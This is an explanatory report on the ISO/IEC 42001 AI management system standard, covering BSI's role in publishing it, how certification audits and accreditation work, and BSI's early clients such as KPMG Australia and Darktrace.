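# BSI and ISO/IEC 42001: publishing and certifying the AI management system standard

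## What is ISO/IEC 42001, and what did BSI publish and launch?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages the artificial intelligence (AI) that it develops, provides or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. In the UK the British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes the same text as BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, and it also sells audits and certificates against it. (Germany's Federal Office for Information Security shares the initials and publishes AI audit criteria of its own. It is a different body.)

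A standard is a document. Certification is a third party's written statement, after an audit, that an organisation's management system meets the standard. Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body such as UKAS in Britain, that a certification body is competent and impartial enough to do that kind of audit. An organisation can buy and follow the standard without hiring an auditor. UK Government policy groups standards, accredited checks, measurement and market surveillance together as the "National Quality Infrastructure", but different institutions run the different parts.

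### Requirements without pass marks

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, a type whose best-known example is ISO 9001 on quality. These standards set requirements for how an organisation runs things, including who decides, what people must write down, how problems come to light and who fixes them. To meet ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation builds an AI management system (AIMS), meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which it directs and controls its AI. The auditor examines the AIMS, whereas a product safety standard, such as one for kettles, can set a limit and a test that the product passes or fails. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 governs the organisation's processes and leaves it to context, contract or law to define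 which risks are unacceptable.

For example, the guidance in the standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces in full, describes an organisation that measures accuracy by an F1 score and sets the score it expects its system to reach. An F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and drops when the system raises false alarms or misses real cases. The standard does not prescribe the metric or the target, so a firm that chose 0.70 and another that chose 0.95 could both conform, as long as each followed a proper process in choosing.

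### How the standard works

Clauses 1 to 3 hold the scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role for the AI systems concerned (provider, developer, customer and so on), who has a stake in them, and where the AIMS begins and ends |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
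| 6. Planning | Define how it will assess and treat risks and assess impacts on people; set AI objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and well-kept records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments, at set intervals and when significant changes arise; put the controls into effect |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits, hold management reviews |
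| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement), deal with their causes, keep improving the AIMS |

Dhiman reads this sequence as the plan-do-check-act cycle familiar from other management standards. The phrase does not appear in the standard, but the clauses fit the cycle closely. Clauses 4 to 7 roughly cover planning, clause 8 doing, clause 9 checking, and clause 10 acting on what the checks found. ISO's management system standards share the same clause numbers and much of the same wording, so a company that already runs an information security system under ISO/IEC 27001 can extend it to AI without starting over.

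Most of what is specific to AI is in clause 6. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications. For the **AI risk assessment**, the bank first chooses its own risk criteria and writes them down, including how it distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable risk. It then identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives, and estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, where it can, their likelihood. It uses these estimates to assign each risk a level, compares the levels with its criteria, and ranks the risks for treatment. The method must give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when assessments are repeated.

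In the **AI system impact assessment**, the bank asks how the system could affect applicants, groups of applicants and society, under both its intended use and foreseeable misuse. For example, it might turn down people from one district more often than their finances justify. The bank must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. Dhiman describes the impact assessment as a duty for systems with high potential impact. Clause 6.1.4 has no such threshold, although the accompanying guidance lets the organisation define the circumstances that call for an assessment, which may have a similar effect in practice.

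The bank then decides how to treat the risks. It chooses **controls**, measures that maintain or change a risk, and compares them with the reference list in Annex A to check that it hasn't left out any necessary ones. Annex A has 38 controls in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle (the largest group, with nine controls), data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. An organisation does not have to adopt all 38, and it can add its own. It records the outcome in a **statement of applicability**, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reasons for including or excluding controls. Management must then approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

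Two organisations can therefore both conform to ISO/IEC 42001 with different sets of controls. The typical control results in a record or a process. In 25 of the 38, the organisation's duty includes the verb "document", applied for example to data sources, the deployment plan or criteria for testing. Some controls go further. One requires the organisation to ensure that its data meet the quality requirements it has set, and another requires it to ensure that it uses the AI system as intended.

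Control A.3.3, for example, requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system, throughout the system's life. The guidance in Annex B suggests confidential or anonymous channels, qualified staff with powers to investigate, a route to management and protection from reprisals. For the bank, good evidence might be a written procedure with a named owner, messages telling employees and contractors that the channel exists, and a log with the date of each concern, who investigated it and what happened next. An auditor could check all of this without running the loan model. Annex B also permits the bank to modify the guidance or implement the control in its own way.

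### Who wrote it, and what a BS number means

Subcommittee SC 42 on artificial intelligence, part of the joint ISO and IEC technical committee JTC 1, prepared the standard, according to the foreword in iTeh Standards' online preview of the text, *Information technology*. National standards bodies represent their countries on such committees, and BSI represents the UK. Gavin Jones, who manages AI standards development at BSI, told Martin Cooper in an interview for BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, that 38 countries participated in SC 42 and another 23 observed. He said the working group that wrote the content included 17 UK experts and more than 80 from other countries.

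The British experts came from ART/1, a committee of around 150 people that BSI convenes. Its members work for companies such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, for government bodies including the National Cyber Security Centre, and for more than 40 smaller firms. ART/1 "mirrors" SC 42, meaning that it agrees a UK position and presents it to the international committee. According to Jones, drafting can take nine months or more. Two months of public comment follow, then discussion of the comments, then a two-month ballot.

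BSI organised one of the 38 national contributions to the standard. Roughly one in six of the experts in the working group were British, and most of those had employers other than BSI. It would therefore be an overstatement for BSI to say that it "wrote the standard". When BSI announced the standard in January 2024, it said more accurately that it "represented UK interests" as a participating member of SC 42.

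National adoption changes very little in the document. BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023), the catalogue entry for BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023, lists the British edition as identical to ISO/IEC 42001. For India's edition, for example, the Bureau of Indian Standards added a foreword explaining that "International Standard" should be read as "Indian Standard" and that the text uses a comma as its decimal marker.

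The same text now has a second British number, BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The European standards organisation CEN approved the text without modification on 13 March 2026, and its rules require members, including BSI, to adopt it nationally by September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standard. Czech reseller technickenormy.cz's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2026) gives the British publication date as 25 March 2026. BSI's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2026) recommends this version for organisations operating in or with the UK and confirms that it has no technical differences from the 2023 version. BSI charges £322 for the 2026 version and offers to discuss a refund with customers who already had the 2023 version and bought the new one by mistake.

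### BSI's two roles

BSI is a private company with a royal charter, which its predecessor first received in 1929. BSI says the charter covers its work as the national standards body and its commercial training, testing, certification and advisory services. Its status as the national standards body rests on an understanding with the government rather than on statute, and they renewed that understanding in 2024 for the first time since 2002, according to BSI (2024).

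The UK Government and BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) is not legally binding, but it contains the most explicit account of how the two roles fit together. It reproduces the charter's objects, among them to "set up, sell and distribute standards" and to sell assessment, certification, training and consultancy. The charter permits the second group only so long as it does not prejudice the standards work. Article 5, under the title "The ring fence", then adds several conditions:

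- BSI may spend the government's annual contribution only on its work as national standards body, and must keep that money entirely separate from the financing of its other activities.
- Management decisions about standards work must not favour BSI's commercial operations to the detriment of that work or its customers.
- Where the two sides collaborate, BSI must offer similar collaboration to outside businesses as far as competition law requires.
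- British Standards must not discriminate between the bodies that certify against them.

The last condition matters for ISO/IEC 42001, because it leaves competing certification bodies free to use the same text on equal terms.

If BSI's standards work makes a loss, BSI will normally cover it with profit from its other businesses. According to its *Annual Report & Accounts 2025*, BSI funds the national standards body through sales of standards and of related training, assurance, certification and advice. The group took in £748.9 million in 2025 and has no shareholders to pay. Its Knowledge Solutions division develops and sells standards, Assurance Services provides training and certification, Regulatory Services certifies and tests products, and a fourth division sells consulting.

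BSI therefore separates its national role from its commercial activities through accounts, management duties and divisions, all under one name. In the memorandum, it also undertakes to avoid confusion between the two. Customers may find the distinction hard to see, because BSI's product page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, lists the standard, training, a pre-certification assessment and certification side by side. Whether this arrangement creates a conflict of interest is a separate question.

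### The launch, step by step

ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023, according to BSI's catalogue entry for the international edition (2023). Jones gives the same date for the British edition. BSI announced the standard in a press release on 16 January 2024, *First-in-kind global guidance to support responsible AI management published* (2024). A launch webinar introduced the standard's scope and how to implement an AIMS, and gave an update on the EU's AI Act.

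BSI's wording in January was loose. Its release opens by stating that BSI had launched an "AI management system", but BSI had published a standard for one, and each organisation has to build the system itself. The headline also calls the document "guidance", although its main clauses are requirements. Some of the press coverage added to the confusion. Tech Monitor noted the December date but reported that the standard had come out in response to a BSI opinion poll. BSI had written only that the launch followed the poll, and a text that takes a year or more to draft and ballot can hardly be a response to a recent survey. The Independent's headline, *First international guideline on AI safety published by UK standards body*, attributed an international publication to the UK body.

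The commercial launch came next. BSI (2024) announced a "package of measures" in Australia on 17 January, and BSI (2024) issued the British version dated 18 January. The package contained:

- certification of an organisation's AIMS against the new standard;
- training courses on AI standards and regulation;
- testing of algorithms for correctness and efficiency;
- assessments of whether an organisation uses its AI responsibly, under the name "AI assurance service" in the British release and "AI Excellence Benchmark Assessments" in the Australian one.

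BSI also said it was working towards becoming a notified body for AI, an organisation that checks certain products under EU law. Neither January release includes dataset testing, although it often appears in descriptions of the package. A brochure from BSI (2024) lists it alongside algorithm auditing, and AI Magazine (2024) reported in May that BSI offered both through a partnership with Citadel AI, which makes algorithm auditing software. These services examine the AI itself, and an organisation can obtain the certificate without buying them.

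Different executives spoke for the two sides of BSI. Scott Steedman, the head of standards, welcomed the publication on 16 January. Manuela Gazzard, the head of regulatory services, presented the package in the British release two days later and described it as something BSI "is developing". Any certification body could now buy the published standard and audit against it, but BSI still had to build its own service for certifying organisations. It received its first accreditation for that work from the Dutch body RvA in December 2024, as BSI (2024) announced.

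## How does BSI audit an organisation, and who checks BSI?

An accredited certificate requires BSI's auditors to examine the client and an accreditation body, such as RvA, to examine BSI. Both work from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for any body that certifies management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules for AI.

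### One audit from application to renewal

Tarn Mutual is a car insurer invented for illustration. It runs a repair estimator that prices damage from photographs, a chatbot for customers, and a tool that ranks job applicants. The brokers who sell Tarn's policies ask mostly about claims, so Tarn puts only the repair estimator in scope.

Tarn applies to BSI and describes the activities, sites and people that its AIMS covers. The length of the audit depends largely on the number of people. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives a table of audit times in auditor days (one auditor working for one day), which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. Tarn has 30 people working on the estimator. For a team that size, the starting figure is 6 auditor days if the organisation only uses an AI system, 8.5 if it is a "producer" responsible for the whole life cycle, and 11.5 if it has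 several roles. Tarn built the estimator and also uses it, so 11.5 looks right. NSAI, the Irish standards authority and also a certifier, describes adjusting the starting figure by percentages for factors such as a regulated sector, a complex system or reliance on outside suppliers.

Staff who work only on the chatbot or the hiring tool don't count towards the 30. A client therefore has some reason to choose a narrow scope, because it makes the audit shorter and presumably cheaper.

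The next step is the contract. BSI's *ISO 42001 Certification* (2025), the terms of its Dutch company, entitles BSI to see the client's datasets and models, including source code and raw data, through supervised walkthroughs or remote tools, without any data leaving the client. Under ISO/IEC 42006, BSI must also ask Tarn before the audit whether any relevant information is too confidential to show. If BSI concludes that it cannot adequately audit the AIMS without that information, the audit must wait until Tarn arranges access.

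The terms also state that BSI "will not investigate nor confirm the truth, accuracy or completeness" of the client's information. The clause seems mainly meant to protect BSI from claims if a client misleads it. Auditors do compare what people tell them with the records, but a client that falsified its records competently might well pass.

Tarn can pay for an optional pre-certification assessment first. Under ISO/IEC 42006, BSI can use it to establish the scope and whether Tarn is ready, but cannot advise Tarn on solutions or use the assessment to shorten the certification audit. For example, BSI could point out that Tarn has no impact assessment for the estimator, but Tarn would have to write one without BSI's help.

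Stage 1 of the certification audit covers documents and readiness. According to NSAI, auditors review the documentation, the scope definition, management's commitment and the design of the controls. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a rival of BSI, describes a visit that usually lasts two days, includes a session with top management, and gives the auditor the information needed to plan stage 2. At Tarn, the auditor notices that the firm wrote down its risk criteria a month after it finished the risk assessment that was supposed to apply them. Tarn has until stage 2 to redo the assessment.

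In stage 2 the auditor checks whether people do what the documents describe. Tarn's procedure requires a claims handler to review every estimate above £5,000. The auditor picks several months, asks for the review records, and talks to two of the handlers. There are no records for March and April because the person who did the reviews was on leave and nobody took over. The auditor also asks how Tarn monitors the estimator's accuracy and what Tarn did when accuracy dropped. Tarn chose its own accuracy target, as the standard allows.

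The missing reviews are a nonconformity. ISO/IEC 17021-1 separates major nonconformities, which cast doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, from minor ones. Before granting a certificate, BSI must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity, but it can accept a credible plan for correcting a minor one. Tarn names a deputy reviewer, reviews the estimates from March and April, and sends BSI the evidence.

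The auditors then recommend certification, but someone outside the audit team has to decide. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI lists a separate BSI document for this process. The person who reviews the audit report needs much the same expertise as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision can have more general knowledge, as long as a different employee did the review. If BSI refuses certification, Tarn has 21 days to appeal, and BSI hears the appeal under its own procedure. The outcome is final, and BSI may charge Tarn for the cost if it loses, so Tarn is better off fixing the problem than appealing.

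BSI's certificate lasts three years and identifies the version of Tarn's statement of applicability that BSI based its decision on, so a later reader can ask for the right list of controls. BSI returns each year for a surveillance audit. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts the length at a third of the initial audit, which for Tarn is about four days. It adds that auditors often check only a sample of the controls at this point, whereas the initial audit covers all those in scope. Between visits, Tarn has to tell BSI about outsiders' complaints about the AI system. After three years, Tarn needs a recertification audit to renew the certificate.

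In all that time, no auditor has had reason to examine the chatbot or the hiring tool. The hiring tool can arguably do a person the most harm, but if it marked down applicants over 50, BSI's auditors would have no reason to find out. Tarn is not being dishonest as long as it describes its certificate accurately. But a job applicant who reads only that "Tarn is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" could easily think this covers the hiring tool, when only the repair estimator falls under the certified management system. The scope on the certificate shows what is covered, and BSI's terms allow BSI to publish it along with the client's name.

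### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to audits of quality, environment, information security and anything else with a management system standard, so it can't go into much detail about any of them. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian accreditation body, prints its clauses next to those of ISO/IEC 42006, and the difference is easiest to see under competence. The general standard tells a certification body to have a process for working out what its auditors need to know. ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimums. Each auditor needs:

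- a university-level education or equivalent professional training;
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and one year or more of work related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers AIMS audits and audit management;
- practice on at least ten audit days or three management system audits in the last five years, partly under a more experienced auditor.

The practice can come from other standards, such as ISO 9001. The requirement of one year of work "related to" AI is also modest, since buying models could count as well as building them.

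The audit team as a whole must also know all the controls in Annex A and how organisations implement them, as well as AI risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias, and the algorithms and methods of machine learning. It must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people to the part of the AIMS that failed. Because one person may not have all this knowledge, the standard lets certification bodies draw on several people.

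Two further rules limit how a certification body can cut its costs. A binding annex governs audit time, so a body cannot win a client by offering to do an eleven-day audit in two days. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars outsourcing, although individual outside auditors can still work under contract. BSI's terms from January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, let it subcontract "the whole or any part" of its services. But they require BSI to comply with the international standards for certification when it does so, so BSI could not subcontract an ISO/IEC 42001 audit if it follows ISO/IEC 42006.

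To lead a team, an auditor must have taken part in all stages of at least three management system audits under an experienced AIMS auditor who has carried out at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people anywhere had done that in 2025, so the standard temporarily allows three ISO/IEC 27001 audits to replace the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The exception lasts for up to two years after the year of publication, which seems to mean until the end of 2027. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 have the same structure, and information security auditors know how to follow a control from a document to a log, but they will have had less practice in judging whether an organisation took the affected people seriously in its impact assessment. Some such exception was probably unavoidable, since otherwise nobody could have led the first audits, but a client who signs up in 2026 could reasonably ask BSI how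 many AIMS audits its lead auditor has done.

### The "wild west" warning

BSI announced the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006 on 21 July 2025 and presented it as protection against bad auditors. Its global digital director warned of a "'wild west' of unchecked providers" and of "radically different levels of assessment" (BSI, 2025).

BSI competes with those providers. In the same release, BSI mentions its certificate for KPMG Australia and says the Big Four accountancy firms are understood to be "following in BSI's footsteps". BSI used the phrase again in November, when it announced its accreditation by UKAS.

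The worry is still reasonable, because accreditation is voluntary and a firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it. When UKAS first asked certification bodies about their plans, it also asked how many non-accredited certificates they had already issued. An unaccredited provider isn't necessarily careless, since BSI certified KPMG Australia a month before it announced any accreditation for this work. The July release does not help much in judging the size of the problem. It describes no bad audit, and its figure of "hundreds of firms" in the UK refers to AI assurance services of every kind, many of them from AI developers, rather than to bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

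### What an accreditation body checks

RvA, the Dutch body, sets out its method in *Accreditation of certification bodies for management systems (EN-ISO/IEC 17021-1)* (2025). It reads the certification body's procedures, visits its office, goes through files on clients and staff, and watches auditors at work. For an initial accreditation, it normally observes both stages of an audit for at least one client, and it wants the conclusions from stage 1 before it observes stage 2. If RvA had picked Tarn, its assessor would have been in the room when BSI's auditor asked for the March and April records, judging whether the auditor noticed the gap and graded it correctly.

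RvA also interviews the chair of the committee that safeguards the body's impartiality, or sits in on one of its meetings. Its examples of serious failings give a fair idea of what it is looking for:

- the body cannot show that an auditor is competent;
- it mixes certification with consultancy;
- it issued a certificate while nonconformities were still open;
- auditors missed something essential, or graded it so wrongly that the decision was or would have been wrong;
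- so many records are missing that RvA can no longer tell whether a decision was reliable.

RvA checks only a small sample of a certification body's files. In each technical area, it reviews one file if the body has fewer than 25 valid certificates, two if it has 25 to 99, and 15 if it has more than 4,900. For a body that is already accredited, these are the totals for a four-year cycle. Accreditation is therefore decent evidence that BSI has suitable people and procedures, but much weaker evidence that it was right to issue any particular certificate.

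The UKAS schedule for BSI, dated 17 April 2026, lists both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 as the basis for BSI's AI accreditation. For ISO 9001, the schedule lists individual economic sectors, from agriculture to social services. For ISO/IEC 42001, it lists only four roles (developer, provider, user and producer), so it does not show whether BSI has particular strength in, say, medical AI. Milton Keynes is the only BSI office ticked for AI management systems, although the accreditation lets BSI certify clients in other countries.

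### Who was first

RvA started its pilot with three certification bodies. Its *Pilot for accreditation of certification of AI management systems under ISO 42001*, dated 14 August 2024, reports that assessments were under way and that the participants were sharing the development costs equally. BSI announced its accreditation on 9 December, and DNV, a Norwegian rival, followed on 16 December.

RvA gives a different date. In *Our customer awareness*, part of its report on 2024, it states that it accredited the first two companies, which it doesn't name, in January 2025. The companies may have announced their accreditation before RvA had formally completed it. A week between two press releases is a poor basis for ranking BSI ahead of DNV, and DNV claims only to be "one of the first".

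UKAS took longer. It asked for expressions of interest by 31 March 2024, and its *Pilot accreditation update* reports eight applications for the first phase. Its news list shows a second call in May 2025. By September 2025 UKAS was observing audits in the UK, the US, China and India. It named a first group of seven bodies that were close to finishing: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Another 12 were working on their applications.

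BSI was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 before the other six bodies. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025, and UKAS confirms that it was the first it had granted for the standard. BSI's opening sentence overstates this by calling BSI the first body "in the world accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service", without naming the standard. UKAS had by then been accrediting organisations for 30 years.

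BSI was not the first body in the world to be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. There are several accreditation bodies, so more than one company can claim a first. Schellman (2024), a US audit firm, announced that it had become the first accredited by ANAB eleven weeks before BSI announced its accreditation from RvA. ANAB also accredited DEKRA (2025) and DQS (2026) before it accredited BSI. Intertek (2025) went to JAS-ANZ, the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand, and TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced the first accreditation of a certification body in Japan.

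When BSI (2026) announced its ANAB accreditation, it claimed to be the first with accreditation from ANAB, UKAS and RvA. The claim is probably true, since no rival seems to have announced that combination earlier. But BSI chose which three accreditors to count, and holding both UKAS and RvA accreditation was no longer unusual by January, when TÜV NORD received the two together.

| Date of announcement, report or handover | Certification body | Accreditation body |
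|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2024 | Schellman | ANAB |
| 9 December 2024 | BSI | RvA |
| 16 December 2024 | DNV | RvA |
| 30 July 2025 | Intertek | JAS-ANZ |
| 4 November 2025 | DEKRA | ANAB |
| 17 November 2025 | BSI | UKAS |
| 20 January 2026 | TÜV Rheinland Japan | ISMS-AC (Japan) |
| 30 January 2026 | TÜV NORD | UKAS and RvA |
| 26 February 2026 | DQS | ANAB |
| 10 March 2026 | BSI | ANAB |

BSI's lead in UKAS accreditation lasted a few months at most. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported on 9 March that ISOQAR, which had also taken part in the pilot, is accredited too. LRQA also has UKAS accreditation. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* confirms that the pilot is over and that UKAS's regular operations team now handles applications. A British company that wants an accredited certificate can therefore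 get quotes from several bodies, all of which must follow the same rules on auditors and audit time.

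## Which organisations did BSI certify first, and what did the certificates cover?

KPMG Australia, an accounting and consulting firm with about 10,000 staff, was the first organisation BSI certified. The firm set up a team to prepare for BSI's audit in February 2024, two months after the standard came out. BSI (2024) announced the certification on 16 October 2024. When BSI announced its Dutch accreditation that December, it wrongly dated KPMG's certificate to "last month".

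BSI describes a detailed audit of KPMG's approach to AI, covering governance, project management and how staff apply the firm's "Trusted AI" practices. Accounting Times' *KPMG Australia bolsters AI with BSI certification* (2024) reports that the auditor travelled from overseas. techpartner.news' *KPMG Australia becomes world's first to achieve ISO AI certification* (2024) attributes this to the newness of the certification, so BSI probably had nobody in Australia who could do it. KPMG had already given staff KymChat, a private version of ChatGPT, in March 2023 and offered it to clients that July. KymTax, a tax research and drafting tool, followed in June 2024.

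KPMG also had a commercial reason to get certified early. In *Trusted AI ISO Certification* (2026), a client factsheet, KPMG Australia offers "end-to-end support" to companies that want the same certificate and presents its own as proof of practical experience.

### First by BSI, not first in the world

BSI called KPMG Australia the first organisation in the world to achieve certification "by BSI". The claim is false without "by BSI", but several people left those words out. *KPMG Australia achieves world-first in responsible AI certification* (2024), on Consultancy.com.au, called it the first organisation worldwide to receive the certification. The techpartner.news headline has the same mistake, although the article mentions BSI. KPMG Australia still describes itself as "the first firm certified to this standard" on its KymChat product page, *KPMG KymChat and KymX Agentic Enterprise™ platform*.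 In its March 2026 factsheet, the firm claims only to be the first in Australia.

SGS, a Swiss rival of BSI, had certified a client almost a year earlier. AI Clearing, a Texas company whose software tracks progress on construction sites, announced in November 2023 that SGS had certified its AI management system against the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. According to SGS, the audit process took six months, and it certified the company against the published standard after a follow-up assessment. SGS gives no date for the follow-up, but *AI Clearing Achieves World's First ISO 42001 Certification*, a press release from ISMS.online, whose compliance software AI Clearing used, is dated 2 May 2024, five months before KPMG's announcement. KPMG was therefore not first, even if certificates against the draft are excluded.

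### What KPMG's certificate covers

Neither BSI nor KPMG stated the certificate's scope when they announced it, and KPMG's factsheet omits the scope too. The certificate itself should state it. For example, an information security certificate that BSI (2024) issued and BCS put on its website limits the scope to one operations team's activities. That certificate also gives the address of BSI's client directory, where anyone can validate a printed copy.

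A certificate's wording can make a large difference to what it covers. LRQA (2026) certified ANS Group, a Manchester company, for ISO/IEC 42001 in its "role as an AI User" of third-party Copilot tools. ANS published the certificate, so customers can see this scope. A KPMG client who has only the announcement can't tell whether KPMG's certificate is equally narrow or covers the whole firm.

KPMG comes closest to stating a scope on its KymChat page, where it writes that its certified system underpins KymChat and that KymChat operates within an "organisation-wide framework". This suggests a broad scope, but the page is marketing copy, and a certificate can cover only part of an organisation-wide framework.

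The certificate does not cover KPMG firms in other countries. KPMG International lists separate certifications for its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States, and obtained its own in December 2025 (KPMG International, 2025). Schellman, not BSI, certified the American firm, KPMG LLP.

It is also unclear whether KPMG Australia's certificate is accredited. BSI issued it about eight weeks before announcing its first accreditation for the standard, so it cannot have been accredited when issued unless BSI gained accreditation earlier than it said. BSI could have brought the certificate under accreditation later, perhaps at a yearly surveillance audit, but its December announcement doesn't mention such a plan and KPMG's factsheet doesn't mention accreditation. The current certificate would probably show whether it is accredited, since accredited certificates normally carry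 the accreditation body's symbol.

### The 28 cheating cases

In February 2026 news broke that KPMG Australia had caught 28 people using AI to cheat in internal tests since July 2025. One was a partner and registered company auditor, and the other 27 were managers or more junior staff. The partner cheated in a test for a course about AI. According to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*, the tests were open-book and the course materials recommended downloading a reference manual, but the partner broke the rules by uploading the manual to an AI tool and having it answer a question. KPMG's monitoring detected this in August. The firm fined the partner A$10,000 and ordered a resit, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test*.

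This looks bad for a firm that sells advice on AI governance. Its chief digital officer said in 2024 that the certificate showed KPMG was "living and breathing" its commitment to trusted AI, yet a partner broke the AI rules in an AI course. KPMG was also slow to tell the regulator. Cyber Daily's *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026) reports that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) had received no report about the cases before the Australian Financial Review wrote about them in December. KPMG had no duty to report them at that stage, and it voluntarily gave ASIC the information when contacted.

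On the other hand, KPMG had a rule, checked whether people followed it, and penalised a partner who didn't. A management system is supposed to do this. Andrew Yates, then chief executive, said the firm found breaches as soon as it began monitoring in 2024, and responded with an education campaign and technology that blocks access to AI during tests. (Yates left in May 2026 over the firm's handling of a whistleblower, a separate matter, as Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Australia CEO Departs Over Whistleblower Case Handling* (2026) reported.)

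The numbers fit the second reading somewhat better. KPMG runs more than 20,000 internal tests a year, so 28 cases in about seven and a half months is roughly one for every 450 tests. If a firm this size reported no cases, weak monitoring would be a more likely explanation than perfect honesty. But 28 is only the number KPMG caught, and these people cheated after the education campaign had begun. Cheating in tests was also a problem in this industry before AI. The Irish Times notes that all of the Big Four accounting firms have paid fines over it in recent years.

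KPMG promised to disclose future AI cheating cases in its annual results. The results KPMG Australia (2026) announced on 24 August include revenue by division, job cuts and an admission of "our own failings", but do not give the number of cheating cases. The firm may have put the figure in another document.

It is not publicly known whether any of this fell within the scope of BSI's certificate. If the certificate covers how staff use AI across the firm, a partner's upload during a test is within scope. If it covers only how KPMG builds and supplies KymChat, the upload is outside it, at least if the partner used a different tool. The news reports do not name the tool. BSI's description of the audit mentions how people work, which suggests the broader scope. In that case, BSI's auditors had good reason to ask about the cases at the surveillance audit due around October 2025, two months after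 KPMG detected the partner's breach. Neither BSI nor KPMG has said whether the auditors asked.

### Later clients

Darktrace, a British cybersecurity company, has published much more about its certification than KPMG has. It announced its certificate on 23 July 2025, after 11 months of work with BSI (Darktrace, 2025). According to *Two Standards One Strategy*, the slides from a joint BSI and Darktrace webinar (Caballero, Kothuri and colleagues, 2026), Darktrace started in June 2024, passed stage 1 in December and got its certificate in May 2025.

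BSI's assessment, which examined a sample of the AI systems, took 13.5 days of those 11 months. Darktrace therefore spent most of the time on its own work, such as building the management system and auditing it internally. For comparison, the invented insurer Tarn Mutual needed 11.5 auditor days for 30 people. Darktrace employs more than 2,300 people, although the slides don't give the number in scope. BSI issued the certificate before ISO/IEC 42006, which sets binding rules on audit time, was published.

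Darktrace's certificate covers the "production and provision" of AI systems for cybersecurity. Darktrace lists the techniques, from anomaly detection and clustering to its own and other companies' large language models. It calls this scope "particularly wide", which seems fair for its products. The wording doesn't obviously include the AI that Darktrace's staff use in their work, although the slides describe controls for that too.

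The certificate also includes all 38 controls in Annex A, which Darktrace "elected to adopt". A company could apply all 38 to a single chatbot, so adopting every control doesn't mean that the certificate covers all of the company's activities.

Darktrace wanted independent evidence for its customers and an early start on the EU's AI Act. It says two large customers cited the certificate as their reason for skipping the usual long questionnaires and going straight to trying out its products. Darktrace has nearly 10,000 customers, and the claim comes from a webinar that promotes certification, but it is more specific than most of what companies write about these certificates.

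Another client, Umony, had a similar motive. Its software records and reviews bankers' communications to detect misconduct. In BSI's *Umony achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI*, Umony's chief executive says the company wanted to be able to tell banks that "it's safe to let this system review your data". Umony took BSI's optional pre-assessment, which its head of compliance says pushed the company to improve its system before the two-stage audit.

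Miro, which makes an online whiteboard, says large corporate customers want the highest levels of AI governance (Miro, 2025). It announced its certificate as it released new AI features to all users. Miro does not name BSI in the announcement, but BSI presents Miro as a client on its product page.

Accelleo, which supplies AI to the defence sector, received its certificate at a ceremony at BSI's headquarters in April 2026, according to BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026). Its head of information security says that defence "cannot rely on a single standard" and describes ISO/IEC 42001 as one part of a larger set. The most recent example is Loyalty Juggernaut (2026), a Californian company that makes software for customer loyalty programmes and announced its certificate on 25 September.

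| Client | Announced | Scope as described in public |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG Australia | October 2024 | Not stated |
| Darktrace | July 2025 | Production and provision of its AI systems for cybersecurity |
| Miro | August 2025 | Not stated |
| Accelleo | May 2026 | Advisory services, its own and commercial AI technologies, and computing infrastructure hosted in the UK |
| Loyalty Juggernaut | September 2026 | The AI management system for its GRAVTY portfolio of AI agents |
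| Umony | No date given | Not stated |

Umony, Miro and Accelleo don't say how long certification took. Darktrace, Miro and Accelleo already held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for information security, so they had many of the processes they needed. A company starting from nothing should probably not base its schedule on Darktrace's 11 months.

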